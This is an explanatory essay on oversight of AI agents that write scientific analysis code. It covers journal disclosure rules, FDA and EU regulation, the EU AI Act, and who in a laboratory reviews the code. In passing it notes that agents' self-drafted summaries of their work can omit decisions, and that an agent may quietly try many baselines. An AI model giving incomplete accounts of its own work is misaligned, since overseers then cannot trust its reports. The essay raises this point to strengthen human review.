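A team could also appoint a specialist to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest this in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, where they call the specialist an "AI validator expert or AI guarantor". They worry about responsibility gaps, in which an error does harm and no person is clearly answerable for it. Large medical trials already divide responsibility in a similar way, and few people object when the cardiologists rely on a statistician without reading her programs.

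The comparison works only if the validator has a statistician's role. A trial statistician usually helps design the analysis and can refuse to sign it off. A validator who receives 3,000 lines of code a week before submission has little chance to do either. The validator may also be an excellent programmer who doesn't know that a baseline shouldn't cut into a peak. The team would still need a spectroscopist to answer for the scientific choices, while the validator answers for whether the script carries them out.

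### What scientists told Ai2

In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 published interviews with 17 American scientists about which tasks they would trust to AI agents. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, many would gladly delegate time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling routine administration. They disagreed about other tasks. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that one biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results.

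Several participants checked AI answers against the original publications. Ai2 concludes that checking the answer isn't enough, because scientists may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and what information it opened.

Ai2 groups the concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Checking results helps mainly with validation. A plot of an absorption peak can't show whether the agent opened a confidential file, whether it tried 30 baselines before choosing one, or whether anyone can explain the choice.

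The interviews can reveal what kinds of concerns scientists have. If 10% of scientists held a particular concern, a random sample of 17 would include at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.9^17). But the sample is far too small to show how common a view is. If nine of 17 randomly chosen scientists insisted on reading the code, the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 75%. These participants were not a random sample, since Ai2 recruited them through a network from its earlier surveys, and it calls the study exploratory. Ai2 also builds AI tools for scientists, so it has an interest in how people judge them.

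### What journals ask for

The participants saw developing and enforcing guidelines as an urgent problem. Journals have made the most progress on disclosure. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, report that the five publishers with the most journals all require authors to disclose AI use transparently, but that authors often don't.

In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* makes humans responsible for any submitted material that AI helped produce and tells authors to review AI-generated content carefully. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says authors should check the accuracy and validity of AI-generated content, and editors should ask authors how they used AI.

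Some rules mention code directly. *AI and authorship* requires authors to disclose the code generators and analytic agents they use and to verify the code. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat journal PJOHNS, asks authors to describe AI-written code in the abstract and the methods. Guidance for biologists goes further; *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, for example, lists code testing and expert review among the things authors should record.

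| Rule or guidance | Must someone read the code? | What else it asks |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Not stated | Disclose AI use; check accuracy and validity |
| *AI and authorship* | Not stated | Disclose tool, version, dates and tasks; verify the code by an unspecified method |
| PJOHNS | Not stated | Disclose tool, version, date and full prompts |
| *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* | Expert review | Test the code; report what the authors accepted, revised or rejected |
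| Bridgeford and colleagues | Yes | Test it; document it for reuse and publication |
| Auslander | Yes, every line | Test it; ideally have other researchers review it |

The first three are publication rules or norms, and the last three are non-binding advice. Authors can therefore satisfy many of the binding rules without anyone reading the code, provided they disclose that they used AI and check its work in some way.

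*PLOS Computational Biology*, which published the articles by Auslander and by Bridgeford and colleagues, has required authors to share their code since 2021. This allows readers to find an error such as a misplaced baseline, but it doesn't require anyone to check the code.

Disclosures also tend to be vague about how the code was checked. *Pipette, mix, repeat*, a study of how laboratories mix liquids, used a language model to help build its code and declares that a human "reviewed, edited, and validated" all of it. Such a declaration makes clear who is responsible, but readers still need to know what the validation involved.

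Authors give more detail under ACORN, a voluntary checklist that Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek released in November 2026. Its 17 core and five optional items cover which agent the authors used, who made each decision, how far they verified the output and how to reproduce it. The agent drafts the answers from its conversation history, and the authors correct and approve them. This saves work, but authors should compare the draft with the raw logs before approving it, because agents' summaries can leave out decisions.

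Not every field has clear rules for AI work. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) notes that physics has no clear standards for documenting, reporting and verifying it.

ICMJE's January update contains a possible model for a stricter rule. When academic and non-academic authors collaborate, ICMJE says at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. A journal could similarly ask which author or named contributor has read the analysis code, and publish the answer.

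### Regulated laboratories

Drug and device companies face legal requirements that most university laboratories don't. In the United States, the main rule on electronic records is Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations, which dates from 1997. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require an organisation to keep or submit. Its requirements include validating systems for accuracy and reliability, keeping time-stamped audit trails, and using trained people. The rule doesn't generally require anyone to read source code.

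Under this rule, the organisation has to show that a system reliably does its intended job. That is hard to show for an agent that writes a new script for every request, and much easier for a saved script with a fixed version and documented tests. The agent should also have its own account, because otherwise the audit trail will record its changes as the scientist's.

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, covers software that device makers use in production and quality systems. It recommends matching the amount of testing to the harm a failure could cause and accepts less formal testing where the risk is low. The guidance is not binding and doesn't cover ordinary research analysis.

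In the European Union, Annex 11 of the guidelines on good manufacturing practice has required risk-based validation of computerised systems in drug manufacturing since 2011. In July 2025, the European Commission published drafts of a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI. The new annex would keep large language models out of manufacturing uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, it would make qualified staff responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

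The draft is aimed at models that operate as part of the manufacturing process. A fixed script that an agent wrote does not use a model when it runs, so a company could reasonably treat it as ordinary software under Annex 11. But a manufacturer should check the final wording before relying on that distinction.

Companies are still working out how to validate the agents themselves. *VITAL* (2026) proposes a framework for drug development and clinical trials, drawing on interviews with 18 specialists between January and March 2026.

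### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for certain listed purposes, such as marking students' exams or selecting job applicants, and AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. An agent that fits absorption peaks normally falls into neither group.

The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This would cover an agent that a university builds only to analyse its own experiments, but not a general coding agent such as Claude Code, because its developer sells it for many purposes. Using a general agent for research doesn't make it exempt, but it doesn't make it high-risk either, so the oversight duties still don't apply in most laboratories.

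The exemption can end when a tool is used for more than research. Suppose a hospital develops an agent to study macular degeneration and later uses it to recommend treatment for individual patients. The hospital could no longer claim that research was the agent's sole purpose, and the agent might count as a high-risk medical device.

Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, resist relying on it automatically, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't say that overseers must read code. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to December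 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so an organisation planning around these dates should check the current text.

### Who does the reviewing

Most research tools therefore fall outside the rules that require an organisation to provide competent reviewers. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise properly. Users may then become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others helped to cause. In a laboratory, that blame could easily fall on the one doctoral student who knows Python. Data & Society wants the organisations that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

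If a laboratory's agents write 2,000 lines of analysis code a week and a careful reader covers 200 lines an hour, reading everything would take ten hours a week, a quarter of a full-time job. If only a tenth of the code contributes to published results, reading that part would take one hour. Scientists already seem to ration their attention. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise. But a simple-looking request can also produce a silent error, so a laboratory should choose what to read based on how much depends on the result.

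Small laboratories may have nobody who can review AI-written code. *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* says that lab members with programming experience should carefully verify AI-generated code, which assumes that the laboratory has such members. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% believed they had adequate training in them. Training in AI tools differs from the ability to review code, so the survey doesn't show how many laboratories could find a reviewer.

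A department could employ one research programmer to review code for a dozen small groups, much as many universities already share statisticians. Two laboratories could also review each other's code, which takes time but no money. Either way, the reviewer needs the scientific definitions as well as the script. Both arrangements work better if the reviewer gets paid time or credit on the paper, and funders could help by letting grants cover review.
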